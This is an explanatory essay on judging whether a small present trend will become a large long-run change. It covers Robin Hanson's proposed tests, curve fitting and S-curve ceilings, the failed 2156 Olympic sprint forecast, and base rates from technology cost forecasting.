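# How to judge whether a small present trend will become a large long-run change

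## The question and the tests Robin Hanson proposed

People often predict that a small change, such as a slight fall in birth rates each decade or a gain of a few points in the largest firms' market share, will continue until it transforms society. Sometimes they are right. Most people once lived in the countryside, and most now live in cities. But trends often slow, stop or reverse. Judging such a prediction takes some mathematics, history and knowledge of what is causing the change, as well as a view on what to do before the answer is clear. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, proposed a short list of tests for these predictions in "Small Change Good, Big Change Bad?", a 2018 post on his blog Overcoming Bias.

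### The dispute

Hanson came to the subject through an argument about daydreaming. In Overcoming Bias' *How Human Are Meditators?*, written shortly before, he discussed "ems", hypothetical computer emulations of human brains. The blogger Scott Alexander had feared that competition for efficient workers would produce ems whose minds could not wander at work, and that they would have less moral value. Hanson pointed out that meditators try hard to quiet the same brain network that is active when the mind wanders, and regard this as spiritual progress. Alexander replied on Twitter that he was bothered by extreme cuts in mind-wandering, but not by modest ones.

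Hanson concluded that they had ended up in the standard debate about change. Some people see a small change and like it, or at least don't dislike it enough to give something up to reverse it. Others imagine the same change continuing until it is very large and disturbing, and want a stronger response.

His examples come from all over politics. On immigration, one side points to the concrete benefits that immigrants provide now, and the other imagines what a large cumulative inflow would do to culture and political equilibria. On oil, one side wants to prepare for the day it runs out, and the other observes that companies keep finding new reserves to replace the ones they use. On fertility, some wonder whether civilisation can survive a shrinking population, while others answer that population should keep rising for many decades. (That answer has weakened since 2018. The United Nations' *World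 Population Prospects 2024* (2024) put the chance of a population peak this century at 80%, against about 30% a decade earlier. Aris (2026), in *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time*, reported on a new paper that dates the peak to 2056, three decades before the UN's own estimate.)

One of the examples involves a random walk rather than a steady trend. Some people think each generation should choose its own values; others reply that values would then drift randomly and must eventually end up very far from where they began. If the steps are independent and of equal size, the typical distance after *n* steps is the square root of *n* times one step, so a hundred generations of drift would carry values about ten steps away, while a steady trend would carry them a hundred. Hanson has since moved towards the alarmed side, and in later posts on cultural drift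 he warns that civilisations may keep falling and rising indefinitely unless people find new ways to drive adaptation. A reader of Overcoming Bias had suspected that people generally tend to see their own ideas as plausible increments and other people's as wild extrapolations.

### Why both sides can be reasonable

It would be a strange coincidence if today's value of a social parameter, such as the number of immigrants a country admits each year, were exactly the best one. The philosophers Bostrom and Ord (2006) made this point about human intelligence in *The Reversal Test*. Most people who think that raising intelligence would do harm also think that lowering it would do harm. This commits them to the view that the present level is a local optimum, a value from which any small move up or down makes things worse. A parameter that can take a wide range of values has only a few such points,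 so anyone who claims that society is at one should give a reason.

So a small change has a fair chance of being an improvement. But Hanson observes that people usually also believe the best value is not terribly far from the present one, in which case a long run of small changes in one direction will overshoot it. Suppose the best value lies one unit above today's, and that harm grows with the square of the distance from it. Moving half a unit is an improvement, and moving one unit is ideal. Moving two units leaves society exactly as badly off as when it started, and moving ten makes the harm 81 times what it is today. Two people could agree on all these numbers and still quarrel, because one is considering a move of half a unit and the other a move of ten. A reader of Overcoming Bias compared this to food, since one delicious morsel is good for you but a pantryful is not.

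Bostrom and Ord similarly concede in a footnote that their test is less conclusive for very large changes, because a wide interval is more likely than a narrow one to contain a local optimum.

The weak point in this reasoning is the belief that the best value must be close by. People are prone to status quo bias, an irrational preference for whatever they already have. Bostrom and Ord cite a survey of electricity customers in California, some of whom had much more reliable service than others. Each customer was offered six combinations of reliability and price. The service they already had was chosen by 60.2% of the high-reliability group and 58.3% of the low-reliability group, while fewer than 6% of either group chose what the other group had. Some of these customers may have had different needs, but it is hard to believe that so many already had their best option by luck. Status quo bias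 may also explain the feeling that a distant value would be terrible.

Someone alarmed by a trend has a weak case if they can only say that its far end looks strange. They have a stronger case if they can argue that the present state is already near the best, or that changing it would take too much money or effort. Evolution, for instance, has probably kept the ratio of heart size to body size near its best value, because selection would have weeded out worse ones. And an American can think the metric system superior but still oppose adopting it because the switch would be too much trouble.

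### Four terms

A *trend* is a measured quantity that has moved in one direction, at a describable rate, over a stated period. For example, the worldwide average number of births per woman fell from 3.3 in 1990 to 2.3 in 2024, according to UN figures in *Global Population to Peak This Century*, from the International Institute for Sustainable Development (IISD).

*Extrapolation* means extending a trend beyond the data, assuming its pattern holds. If births per woman kept falling by one every 34 years, they would reach zero shortly after 2100, but the UN expects about 10.2 billion people to be alive that year.

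*Doubling time* is the time a growing quantity takes to double. At 2% growth a year, it is about 35 years. Ten doublings would take about 350 years and multiply the quantity by a little over a thousand.

A *limiting factor* is anything that makes a large change harder, slower or costlier than a series of small ones. A company can buy one minor rival without much trouble, but competition authorities are likely to intervene long before it has bought them all.

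### The five considerations

Hanson asks when it is reasonable to restrict a change today out of fear of where it will lead. He offers five considerations, which in plain words come to this:

1. The people raising the alarm should really care about the long run. Hanson has doubts, since returns on investment make influence over the distant future cheap to buy and few people buy much of it.
2. They should say which specific failure turns good choices now into a bad result later. In the simplest models good local choices add up to good long-term ones, so a bad ending needs an extra ingredient, such as a coordination problem or short-sightedness.
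3. Foresight fades quickly with time. The more that can happen between now and some future date, the less anyone can infer about that date.
4. Many more processes limit large changes than limit small ones. A person can cut down on mind-wandering by changing a few habits, while extreme cuts might mean restructuring the brain, which is complex and opaque. Likewise, a fall in the number of firms in each industry does not make it plausible that a single firm will one day own the whole economy.
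5. A long forecast has to rest more on theory than a short one does, and on theory from more fields. Hanson distrusts a bare projection of the data into the far future, and he also distrusts a projection built on theories from only one area.

Hanson says people should be open to the possibility of large, bad, long-term changes, and should hold those who predict them to relatively high standards. He also thinks it is often better to identify markers (observable signs of the larger problem) and prepare to act strongly if they appear than to take big measures immediately.

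### A forecast and a decision

Hanson combines the question of whether the trend will become large with the question of whether anyone should act on it now, but they are easier to answer separately. The first calls for a forecast, which is only one of the things to consider in deciding whether to act. A person can be nearly certain that a change will become large and still have no reason to interfere, because the change is welcome or because acting later will cost no more. A one-in-twenty chance of an irreversible disaster, however, may justify spending a good deal today.

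When Hanson talks about AI, he separates the question of how big it will be from the question of when to work on it. In *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, an interview by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, he accepts that AI will be a big fraction of the world when it arrives and will deserve a fair bit of effort. His reasons for waiting are that people will know more later and that resources saved now will have grown by then. Someone could agree with his entire forecast and still dispute both reasons.

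Three of the five considerations bear directly on the forecast: how fast foresight fades, how many factors could prevent a large change, and how much theory the projection needs. Caring about the long run matters only to the decision. Whether someone cares about the year 2100 is not evidence of how many people will be alive then, and neither are Hanson's doubts that worried people are sincere. His advice about markers also concerns the decision, although choosing a good marker requires some idea of how the trend would unfold.

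The demand for a specific failure bears on both whether a change will be large and whether it will be bad. If the people driving a change can see when it has gone far enough, and can stop, the trend will probably end near the best value, and the alarm is misplaced on both counts. A failure, such as one of coordination, would carry the trend past that point, so identifying one gives a reason both to expect a large change and to dislike it.

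Lawyers know this problem as the slippery slope. In The Volokh Conspiracy's *Slippery Slope June*, the law professor Eugene Volokh points out that the metaphor suggests one fundamental mechanism, when one decision can make another more likely in many different ways. He discusses one of them in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Small Change Tolerance Slippery Slopes*, where he says people may put up with a gradual loss that they would have fought had it come all at once. Showing that this mechanism is at work would take evidence about what people notice, which could not stand in for the evidence about judges needed to show a slope through legal precedent, or the reverse.

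Readers of Overcoming Bias objected most sharply to the point about foresight. One compared it to an argument used by deniers of climate science, and insisted that more uncertainty calls for more caution, not less. Abandoned Footnotes (2010) traces an old conservative version of this thought to Edmund Burke's case against revolution, which holds that people should be warier of major changes than of minor ones because they should be less certain of the effects, even without assuming that those effects will be bad. Bostrom and Ord disagree, arguing that uncertainty covers pleasant surprises too and favours leaving things alone only if the expected losses outweigh the expected gains.

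The reader and Hanson are mostly answering different questions. Hanson is right that nobody can say much about a distant date with confidence. How to respond depends on how bad the bad outcomes are and whether anyone could undo them, and the limits of foresight don't determine either. If the year 2150 is hard to foresee, then "nothing much will have changed by 2150" is a shaky prediction too. On another occasion, a reader of Overcoming Bias made a related objection to Hanson, that a small influence today may still make a large difference later if the world is sensitive to its starting conditions.

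### Is a large change impossible, or only riskier?

Hanson illustrated limiting factors with software, where he said small changes are often trivial and larger ones "nearly impossible, at least without starting again from scratch". Two comments below the post made much the same correction, that large changes to software are perfectly possible but less and less likely to be free of errors or other bad consequences.

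Simple arithmetic supports their point. If each small edit to a program has a 99% chance of breaking nothing, and the edits are independent, a hundred edits will all go well about 37% of the time, and five hundred less than 1% of the time. The true odds are probably worse, because real edits also interfere with each other, and a hundred of them make 4,950 pairs that could clash. But a programmer could still make all five hundred edits and live with the faults, or repair them one after another. Hanson's own exception, starting from scratch, is another option for anyone who has the resources.

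The surviving claim is that the difficulty of a change can grow faster than its size, so a forecaster cannot get the odds of a large change by adding up the easy small ones. This lowers the probability of many large changes, though not to near zero. The size of the reduction depends on how much cost and breakage people will accept along the way.

The correction works against Hanson when we decide how much to worry. People worried about a large change can relax if a limiting factor stops it. But if the factor only makes the change likely to go wrong, they have reason to worry more, because the change may still happen and do more damage.

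### The quantities that did swing

A year before he drew up these tests, Hanson had looked at the matter from the other end. In Overcoming Bias' *How Big Future Change?* he listed "big swing" parameters, quantities that had moved by more than half of their whole possible range over the last few centuries. Only a small percentage of people once lived in cities, and more than half do now. Few nations were democracies. Many people were slaves, and few could read. People worked nearly as many hours a week as they could, and now work for less than half of their waking hours. Average lifespans went from near 30 years to near 80, with some people putting the maximum at 120. (That entry depends on where the range begins. The gain of 50 years is 56% of the distance from 30 to 120, but only 42% of the distance from zero.)

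All of these changes were small once. A sceptic in 1800 could have correctly named several factors that limited the growth of cities, such as disease and the cost of carrying food, but would have been wrong to conclude that cities would stay small, because people found ways round those limits. A list of limiting factors is therefore of little use without some estimate of how hard each would be to remove.

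Hanson's list does not show how often small trends become large changes, because he collected quantities that had moved a long way and did not count the small trends that faded in the same centuries.

Hanson asked whether the future can hold changes as big as those of the past. He argues that it can, even though a share that has already moved most of the way from 0% to 100% has little room left unless it reverses. Such shares seem to limit future change because of a selection effect. The quantities that changed most in the recent past will generally not be the ones that change most in the near future, even if the overall pace of change stays the same, and people who focus on the old ones forget how many others can still change. To test this, he proposed taking the parameters that changed most between the years 500 and 1000, as people in 1000 would have seen them, and finding out whether they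 changed more or less between 1000 and 1500. If he is right, the most famous trend of an age is a poor guide to the next large change, and a small trend that few people are watching may be a better one.

A claim that a small change will become a large one is easiest to judge in a fixed order. The first step is to state the trend exactly and compare the curves that fit it. The next steps are to see how similar trends have fared, find the driver, list the limiting factors, and apply theory from every relevant field. The last step is to decide whether to act now or to choose markers to watch and wait.

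## Stating the trend and comparing the curves that fit it

"Women sprinters are catching up with men" is too vague to test, because it doesn't specify which women, what distance or how soon. *Momentous sprint at the 2156 Olympics?* (Tatem, Guerra and colleagues, 2004) made the claim exact by using about a century of winning times in the men's and women's Olympic 100-metre finals to calculate that the women's time would first fall below the men's in 2156.

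Anyone who predicts that a small change will become large should write down the quantity, its unit, the period the data cover, where the data come from, the level that would count as large, and the date by which they expect the quantity to reach it. Here the quantity is a winning time in seconds, the data are Olympic results up to 2004, and "large" means that the gap between the sexes has closed.

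The choice of quantity can determine the answer. If Tatem and his colleagues had used the women's world record, they would have found no progress since 1988, when Florence Griffith-Joyner ran 10.49 seconds.

It is also best to fix the quantity before looking for a pattern. Kott, Perconti and Leslie (2019), in *Discovering a Regularity*, searched for a long trend in infantry weapons, from longbows to assault rifles. Projectile energy followed no regular path over the centuries, so they multiplied projectile mass, rate of fire, range and muzzle velocity, each raised to some power, and chose the powers and the growth curve at the same time. This produced a trend running from about 1200 to the present. The method is a reasonable way to look for a regularity, but a smooth curve is less impressive when the researchers could also adjust the quantity being measured.

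### How many doublings the claim needs

Some quantities are bounded by definition. A share cannot pass 100%, so a company with 4% of a market can double its share at most four times, to 64%. A running time cannot fall below zero. Other quantities, such as population or economic output, have no such bound, though they may have physical limits.

For a quantity without a bound, the useful question is how many doublings separate today's level from the level that counts as large. The answer is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio between them: a tenfold rise takes 3.3 doublings, and a millionfold rise takes about 20. Multiplying by the doubling time gives the date. At 2% growth a year, the arithmetic runs like this:

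| Years of 2% growth | Doublings | Quantity multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.9 | 7.2 |
| 1,000 | 29 | 400 million |
| 8,000 | 229 | 6 × 10⁶⁸ |

A quantity that grows 2% a year becomes about 7 times larger in a century, 400 million times larger in 1,000 years, and 10⁸⁶ times larger in 10,000 years. Many things have grown sevenfold in a century. Growing 400 million times larger takes about 29 doublings in a row, and a forecaster should be able to explain why none of them will fail to happen. Growth by a factor of 10⁸⁶ is impossible for any stock of physical objects on Earth, because the whole planet contains only about 10⁵⁰ atoms. A forecast of continued 2% growth can therefore be modest or absurd, depending on how far ahead it extends.

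Small errors in the rate also compound. If the true rate is 1% a year, a forecast based on 2% will be too high by a factor of 2.7 after a century and 19,000 after a thousand years.

### Four ways to continue a line

Linear growth adds the same amount each year, so the percentage rate falls as the quantity rises. Exponential growth adds the same percentage each year. Logistic growth, the usual form of S-curve, starts out nearly exponential and levels off at a ceiling, *K*. Its percentage rate at any moment is *r*(1 − *N*/*K*), where *N* is the current level and *r* is the rate at the very start. The yearly increase is greatest at half the ceiling, the curve's turning point.

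In hyperbolic growth the percentage rate rises in proportion to the quantity itself. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before, and the formula reaches infinity at a finite date, *T*. (A well-known formula of 1960 for world population has almost exactly this form.)

In the table below, all four curves start at 100 and initially grow at 2% a year. The logistic curve has a ceiling of 1,000. In the formulas, *t* is the number of years, *N*₀ is the starting level, and *A*, *b* and *C* are constants found by fitting.

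| Curve | Formula for *N* | 10 years | 25 years | 45 years | 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | *N*₀ + *bt* | 120 | 150 | 190 | 300 |
| Exponential | *N*₀eʳᵗ | 122 | 165 | 246 | 739 |
| Logistic | *K*/(1 + *A*e⁻ʳᵗ) | 122 | 162 | 232 | 506 |
| Hyperbolic | *C*/(*T* − *t*) | 125 | 200 | 1,000 | infinite at year 50 |

After ten years, the four answers are within about 4% of one another, a difference that ordinary measurement error could hide. After 45 years, the highest is more than five times the lowest. The exponential and logistic curves stay close to each other for much longer than the others do. This is a problem because most arguments about growth are about which of those two is right.

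### Why early data cannot reveal a ceiling

A little algebra shows how closely they agree. Early in logistic growth, *A*e⁻ʳᵗ is so much larger than 1 that the 1 in the formula hardly matters, and *N* is nearly equal to (*K*/*A*)eʳᵗ. Call this matching exponential *E*. Since *A*e⁻ʳᵗ is the same thing as *K*/*E*, the logistic formula becomes

*N* = *K*/(1 + *K*/*E*).

Multiplying out gives *N* + *NK*/*E* = *K*, and rearranging that gives

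*N* = *E*(1 − *N*/*K*).

The logistic curve therefore falls below its matching exponential by a percentage equal to the share of the ceiling it has reached. It is 1% lower than the exponential at 1% of the ceiling, and 10% lower at 10%.

In practice the shortfall is even harder to see, because a forecaster does not know the matching exponential and has to fit one to the data. A slightly lower growth rate removes most of the shortfall. Suppose the data run from 1% to 10% of the ceiling and *r* is 2%. An exponential growing at 1.92% can then stay within 1.3% of the logistic curve throughout. If the data run up to 25% of the ceiling, the best-fitting exponential stays within about 5%.

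The estimated ceiling is therefore sensitive to small errors in the data. Three exact readings are enough to determine a logistic curve. In one example, the true ceiling is 1,000 and three readings are spaced evenly in time, so that the matching exponential triples from each reading to the next. The first two readings are exact, and the last is off by 5%.

| Level at the last reading | Shortfall from matching exponential | Estimated ceiling, last reading 5% too low | Estimated ceiling, last reading 5% too high |
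|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of ceiling | 1% | 79 | none |
| 10% of ceiling | 10% | 461 | none |
| 25% of ceiling | 25% | 682 | 1,771 |
| 50% of ceiling | 50% | 813 | 1,281 |

"None" means that no logistic curve passes through the three readings, because they rise faster than an exponential. At 10% of the ceiling, a 5% error in one reading can halve the estimated ceiling or make it impossible to estimate one.

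More readings help less than one might hope. Crozier, in *Forecasting s-curves is hard*, generated data from a known S-curve, added error, and refitted the curve as each new point arrived. The fit was still wrong with more than 40 points, and became accurate only once the data had begun to level off.

A test in *Sigmoids behaving badly* gives only weak evidence that early data can reveal the ceiling of a sigmoid (any S-shaped curve). Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021) took five noisy readings from a logistic curve with a ceiling of 1, the last at 27% of the ceiling, and repeated this 500 times. The average estimate of the ceiling was 0.88, or 1.04 when they supplied the true growth rate. However, they had assumed beforehand that the ceiling was equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 2. The average of that range is 1, so a forecaster with no data would have got the right answer.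 They also warn that a single trial is far more uncertain than the average of 500.

All these examples assume that the true curve is logistic, so growth slows from the start, though imperceptibly at first. Real growth may not slow until later. Sandberg and colleagues describe a curve that is exponential until it reaches half its ceiling and then starts to bend. Even infinitely many perfect measurements taken below that halfway point would fit any higher ceiling equally well. Something like this can happen when a new technology spreads, because the first buyers are enthusiasts and their behaviour may be no guide to how everyone else will behave. In one of the paper's simulations, two epidemics with quite different rates of immunity followed the same path for 18 days and then diverged sharply.

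Forecasters who fit S-curves anyway tend to place the turning point too early, close to the present, and the ceiling too low, at about twice the current level. In 1956 the geologist M. King Hubbert forecast that world oil production would peak between 1985 and 2000. Others have been predicting an imminent peak ever since, but production has kept rising. A July 2020 paper put the eventual number of COVID-19 infections worldwide at 14.12 million; Sandberg and colleagues noted in 2021 that the count was already at least ten times that. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (2026), a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, reports a similar error in an S-curve fitted to AI time horizons, the lengths of task that AI systems can complete.

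Sandberg and colleagues recommend treating an early estimate of the ceiling as a lower bound, unless there is reason to think that growth will start to slow very early. So a sceptic who replaces an exponential with an S-curve is right that growth will end, but may have no better idea of when.

### Choices that sway a fit

Two honest people can fit the same kind of curve to the same quantity and get different results, because fitting involves choices that the graph does not show.

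One is the start date. *2024 Olympic Games Statistics* (Nakamura, 2024) lists the men's 100m winning times up to the Tokyo Games, and *Olympics 100m champions* (Purohit) gives 9.79 seconds for Paris in 2024. A straight line through the results from 1984 to 2024 falls by 0.023 seconds per Games. A line that starts in 2008 rises by 0.037 seconds per Games, because Usain Bolt won the first two of those finals in times that nobody has matched at the Olympics since. Depending on the start date, someone could truthfully report that men are getting faster or that they are getting slower.

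Which curve fits best also depends on how error is measured. Suppose a quantity has grown from 10 to 1,000, and a curve misses by 10% at both ends. The misses are 1 and 100. Least squares, the usual method, squares them, so the recent miss counts 10,000 times as much. Fitting the logarithms instead gives the two misses roughly equal weight. Logarithms are the better choice if the errors in the data are a fixed percentage of the quantity, but if the errors are of a fixed size, logarithms give too much weight to early readings that are mostly noise.

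Curves also differ in their number of parameters, the constants that can be adjusted to fit the data. A straight line has two and a logistic curve has three. Adding parameters never makes the best fit worse, and a formula with as many parameters as data points can usually pass through every point. Such a formula fits the chance variation in the data as well as the trend, which is called overfitting, and its forecasts are often far off.

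Statisticians discourage adding parameters just to improve the fit by penalizing each one. Under the usual version of one such penalty, the Bayesian information criterion, an additional parameter must make the data more probable by a factor of at least the square root of the number of data points, which is about 11 for 120 points. Kott and colleagues used this criterion to compare an exponential with four faster curves for the weapons they studied, and they warn that assuming an exponential in advance could have misled them.

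Penalising extra parameters guards against seeing patterns that are not there, but it cannot make up for missing information. When a trend has reached only 10% of its ceiling, the logistic curve's third parameter barely improves the fit, so a criterion with such a penalty will tend to favour the exponential even when a ceiling exists. This result means that the data do not justify adding a bend to the curve, but people easily misread it as a prediction that there will be no bend.

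A harder test is to hide the later data, fit each curve to the earlier part, and see which comes closest to the hidden data. This penalises overfitting directly. But if the whole record comes from before the slowdown, the hidden data does too, so the test can't check how well each curve predicts the slowdown.

A close fit does not identify the process behind the data. Sandberg and colleagues cite 1998 work by Nigel Meade and Towhidul Islam, who simulated data from known processes and found that measures of fit alone were not enough to tell which process had produced the data. In *Quantitative Technology Forecasting*, Tsai, Berleant and colleagues (2023) reviewed 25 studies that extrapolate technology trends. They note that success depends on picking a suitable curve, and that forecasters have no generally accepted best method.

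### The sprint forecast

The 2156 forecast passed the ordinary checks. Straight lines accounted for 88% of the variation in the men's winning times and 79% in the women's. Tatem and colleagues also tried more complicated curves but found no evidence that the extra parameters significantly improved the fit. They saw no sign of a plateau in either sex's times.

"Momentous sprint at the 2156 Olympics?" fits straight lines to the winning Olympic 100-metre times, which fall by about 0.011 seconds a year for men and 0.017 for women. Extended to 2008, the lines give 9.73 seconds for men, plus or minus 0.144, and 10.57 seconds for women, plus or minus 0.232. By 2156 the lines would have just crossed, with a winning time of 8.079 seconds for women and 8.098 for men.

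The crossing date depends on the difference between the two slopes, which is only about 0.006 seconds a year. If the women's line fell 10% more slowly from 2008 onwards, the crossing would come almost 60 years later. This sensitivity is why the paper's 95% confidence interval for the date runs from 2064 to 2788.

In the best-known reply, a short letter to *Nature* titled *Sprint research runs into a credibility gap*, Kenneth Rice (2004) pointed out that, by the same analysis, sprinters would record times of less than zero seconds in about 2636. A time of 10.57 seconds that falls by 0.0168 seconds a year reaches zero after about 630 years. A straight line was the wrong kind of curve for sprint times, however well it fitted, because a falling line eventually passes below any lower limit.

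*The gender gap in 100-meter dash times*, a case study from Calling Bullshit, a website about misleading uses of data, also extends the line backwards. The line gives a winning time of about 40 seconds at the first ancient Olympics in 776 BC, which is the pace of a gentle jog. The case study also cites a high-school biology class in Texas, which objected that the researchers had extrapolated 104 years of results over several centuries without explaining what makes sprinters faster.

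Another critic, in *Progression in Athletics?*, faulted both the data and the logic. One winning time every four years is a small and erratic sample, and the average of each year's ten best performances would be better. There is also reason to expect a curve instead of a line. An athlete gains more by going from two training sessions a week to three than by going from three to four, and a whole sport learning to train harder should show the same diminishing returns. The critic adds that the article was not meant to be taken entirely seriously, and Calling Bullshit suspected the same.

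Whether or not the paper was a joke, its forecast was precise and has now been tested at five Games. The two straight lines through its figures for 2008 and 2156 give the forecasts for the years in between.

| Games | Men, forecast | Men, actual | Women, forecast | Women, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 9.73 | 9.69 | 10.57 | 10.78 |
| 2012 | 9.69 | 9.63 | 10.50 | 10.75 |
| 2016 | 9.64 | 9.81 | 10.44 | 10.71 |
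| 2021 (Tokyo 2020) | 9.59 | 9.80 | 10.35 | 10.61 |
| 2024 | 9.55 | 9.79 | 10.30 | 10.72 |

The men's line forecast well at first. Bolt twice ran faster than it predicted, so in 2012 the model might have seemed slightly too cautious. Since then the men have been slower than forecast by a growing amount. The women have been slower than forecast at every Games, and by 2024 the gap was 0.42 seconds, nearly twice the paper's margin of error for 2008.

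Repeating the winning times of 2004 (9.85 seconds for the men and 10.93 for the women) would have predicted the five Games better than the fitted line did. The average error would have been 0.11 seconds instead of 0.14 for the men, and 0.22 instead of 0.28 for the women. Sprinters did get faster, but by too little for the fitted line to be more accurate than assuming no change.

*Calling Bullshit* refitted the lines after the 2016 Games. The men's line had barely changed, but the women's had flattened enough to delay the predicted crossing by more than eighty years. The original date deserved very little confidence if twelve years of new data could move it that far.

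The gap between the sexes, the forecast's main subject, did shrink, from 1.09 seconds in 2008 to 0.93 in 2024. That is a drop of 0.16 seconds, when the lines implied only 0.09. Someone who looked only at the gap could have counted this as a success, but most of the drop came from the men's winning time getting slower after Bolt, which the model could not have predicted.

### How far ahead a fit can be trusted

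A well-fitted curve summarizes what has happened. It gives the current level and rate of change more reliably than the last two readings would, and it makes a real departure from the trend easier to notice. It can also be extrapolated a short way, because curves that are close to each other over the data usually stay close for a while afterwards.

A forecaster can work out in advance how long the curves will agree. The forecaster keeps every curve that fits about equally well, discards any that break a known bound, and extends the rest to the date in the claim. If all of them reach the level that counts as large, or none does, the forecaster doesn't need to choose between them. In the earlier example, where all four curves start at 100, a claim that the quantity will pass 115 within ten years holds on every curve. A claim that it will pass 700 within a century holds on the exponential and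 hyperbolic curves but fails on the other two. Fitting the same early data more carefully is unlikely to show which curve is right.

Information from outside the data can sometimes help estimate the ceiling. An epidemic cannot infect more people than there are, so the size of the population puts an upper limit on the ceiling before the curve begins to bend. The true ceiling may be lower, and estimating it requires knowing how the disease spreads and how many people are immune.

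## How often and how long past trends have continued

When several curves fit the data about equally well, a forecaster can still look up what happened to other trends that once resembled this one. A *base rate* is how often something happened in a set of comparable past cases. It is best to work out the base rate before thinking about causes, because people who start with causes can usually find an explanation for whatever they already expect, and then have no number to check it against.

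### Testing forecasts on old data

Technology has some of the best records, since companies and governments have tracked what many products cost. A *backtest* is a test of a forecasting method on past data, using only what people knew at the time. In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) backtested six formulas on 62 technologies, including transistors, aluminium and beer. They had 10 to 39 years of figures on production and inflation-adjusted unit cost for each technology. They fitted each formula to the figures up to some past year and measured how far its forecasts were from the later costs.

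Wright's law, which Theodore Wright proposed for aeroplanes in 1936, gave the best forecasts. Under this law, cost falls by a fixed percentage each time the total number of units ever made doubles. The general form of Moore's law, under which cost falls by a fixed percentage each year, did nearly as well. A formula that combined the two overfitted the earlier data, and its errors on the later data were so large and erratic that the researchers dropped it.

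It seems odd that a calendar should forecast costs nearly as well as a count of what factories have made. The explanation is that total production itself grew roughly exponentially in almost every case. Suppose it grows at a rate *g*, so that *x* = *x*₀eᵍᵗ, while cost falls at a rate *h*, so that *c* = *c*₀e⁻ʰᵗ. The first equation gives *t* = ln(*x*/*x*₀)/*g*, and putting that into the second gives

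*c* = *c*₀(*x*/*x*₀)⁻ʷ, where *w* = *h*/*g*.

This is Wright's law. If *g* is 20% a year and *h* is 10%, each doubling of total production cuts the cost by 29%, and the two laws give the same forecast.

The forecasts from Moore's law and Wright's law would differ if factories stopped expanding. Moore's law would still predict that the cost falls at the old rate, while Wright's would predict a slower fall. Nagy and colleagues had too few cases of this kind to find out which law forecasts them better. Their backtest is therefore mostly evidence about trends whose inputs were still growing, and a poor guide to a trend whose inputs are about to run short. A follow-up, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), again found Wright's law only slightly better. When one law forecast too much progress, the other usually did too, and by a similar amount.

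### How quickly the errors grow

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, asked how large an error forecasters should expect. They began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs had not clearly fallen. For the other 53, they projected the latest cost forward at the average yearly change over the previous five years. This gave them 6,391 forecasts up to 20 years ahead.

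They treated the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift. Each year it changes by a fixed amount, the drift, plus a random shock. The shocks accumulate, so a shock in one year shifts the cost in every later year.

The size of the error follows from this. Let *K* be the standard deviation of a single year's shock, *m* the number of yearly changes used to estimate the drift, and *T* the number of years ahead. The forecast misses for two separate reasons. One is that *T* new shocks will arrive, and their variances add up to *K*²*T*. The other is that the forecaster has misjudged the drift. An average over *m* years has a variance of *K*²/*m*, and extending it for *T* years multiplies that by *T*². Together they make

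variance of the error = *K*²(*T* + *T*²/*m*).

The table below works this out for 15 years of data and yearly shocks of about 10%. About two-thirds of outcomes should fall within the "typical miss". When Farmer and Lafond compared the formula with real costs, they found squared errors about twice as large as it predicts, and the last column allows for this. The simple formula ignores the fact that good and bad years tend to come in runs.

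| Years ahead | *T* + *T*²/*m* | Share due to misjudged drift | Typical miss, simple formula | Typical miss, squared errors doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6.7 | 25% | factor of 1.3 | factor of 1.4 |
| 15 | 30 | 50% | factor of 1.7 | factor of 2.2 |
| 30 | 90 | 67% | factor of 2.6 | factor of 3.8 |

Future surprises and uncertainty about the true rate contribute equally to the error when a forecast reaches as far ahead as the data reach back. In longer forecasts, uncertainty about the rate matters more, and the error grows almost in proportion to their length. Fifteen years of data can support a rough forecast for the next fifteen, but a forecast for the next thirty could easily be wrong by a factor of four.

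The direction of a trend is much easier to forecast than its size. Suppose the cost in the table has been falling by about 10% a year. Even with the squared errors doubled, the chance that it will be no lower than today is about 9% after five years, 3% after 15 and 1% after 30. The chance shrinks because the expected fall grows faster than the error. But this calculation assumes that the true drift never changes, which is a strong assumption over 30 years.

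Farmer and Lafond found some evidence that drift is fairly stable over shorter periods. Their forecasts improved as they used more past data, up to 16 years, the most they tried in the main test. If rates of progress changed often, the older data would have made the forecasts worse. Some trends in their data broke, and the measured errors include those breaks. More than 11 years ahead, progress tended to be slightly slower than forecast, though few records were long enough to test this.

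### Years or doublings

Hanson's third consideration was that foresight fades quickly with time. He gave a more exact version in the podcast transcript *Why Our Crystal Balls Are Shrinking* (Fox Business, 2016). He thinks people can see a certain number of economic doublings ahead, however long those take. The economy now doubles about every 15 years. When it took a thousand years to double, seeing a few doublings ahead meant seeing a few thousand years ahead.

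Farmer and Lafond's data give this idea some support, because the technologies that improved fastest also had the largest yearly shocks. Take one technology whose cost falls by 5% a year and another whose cost falls by 39%, which is about the rate for transistors. Their fitted line puts the yearly shocks at about 6% for the first and 40% for the second. With 15 years of data on each, the simple formula gives these typical misses:

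| Forecast | Slow technology | Fast technology |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years ahead | factor of 1.3 | factor of 5.1 |
| Two halvings of cost ahead | factor of 1.7 (28 years) | factor of 2.1 (under 3 years) |

The forecasts differ enormously in quality when compared over the same number of years, but are about equally good over the same number of halvings. So a claim about a fast trend should extend fewer years into the future than a claim about a slow one, even if both trends have equally long records.

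### The record of people who made long forecasts

Forecasts by people are harder to check than formulas, which anyone can rerun on old data. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* describes difficulties such as vague wording and statistics that governments may have stopped collecting by the time the forecast falls due. A published hit rate therefore depends heavily on who scored the forecasts and how.

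In *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, Kott and Perconti (2018) collected 81 forecasts about land warfare in 2020 from five works written around the 1990s, one of them a novel. Ten senior US Army scientists scored the forecasts from 0 (not true at all) to 1 (entirely true), and the average was 0.76. If a score of at least 0.5 counts as a success, 81% of the forecasts succeeded, and 89% pointed to a line of research that still looked promising.

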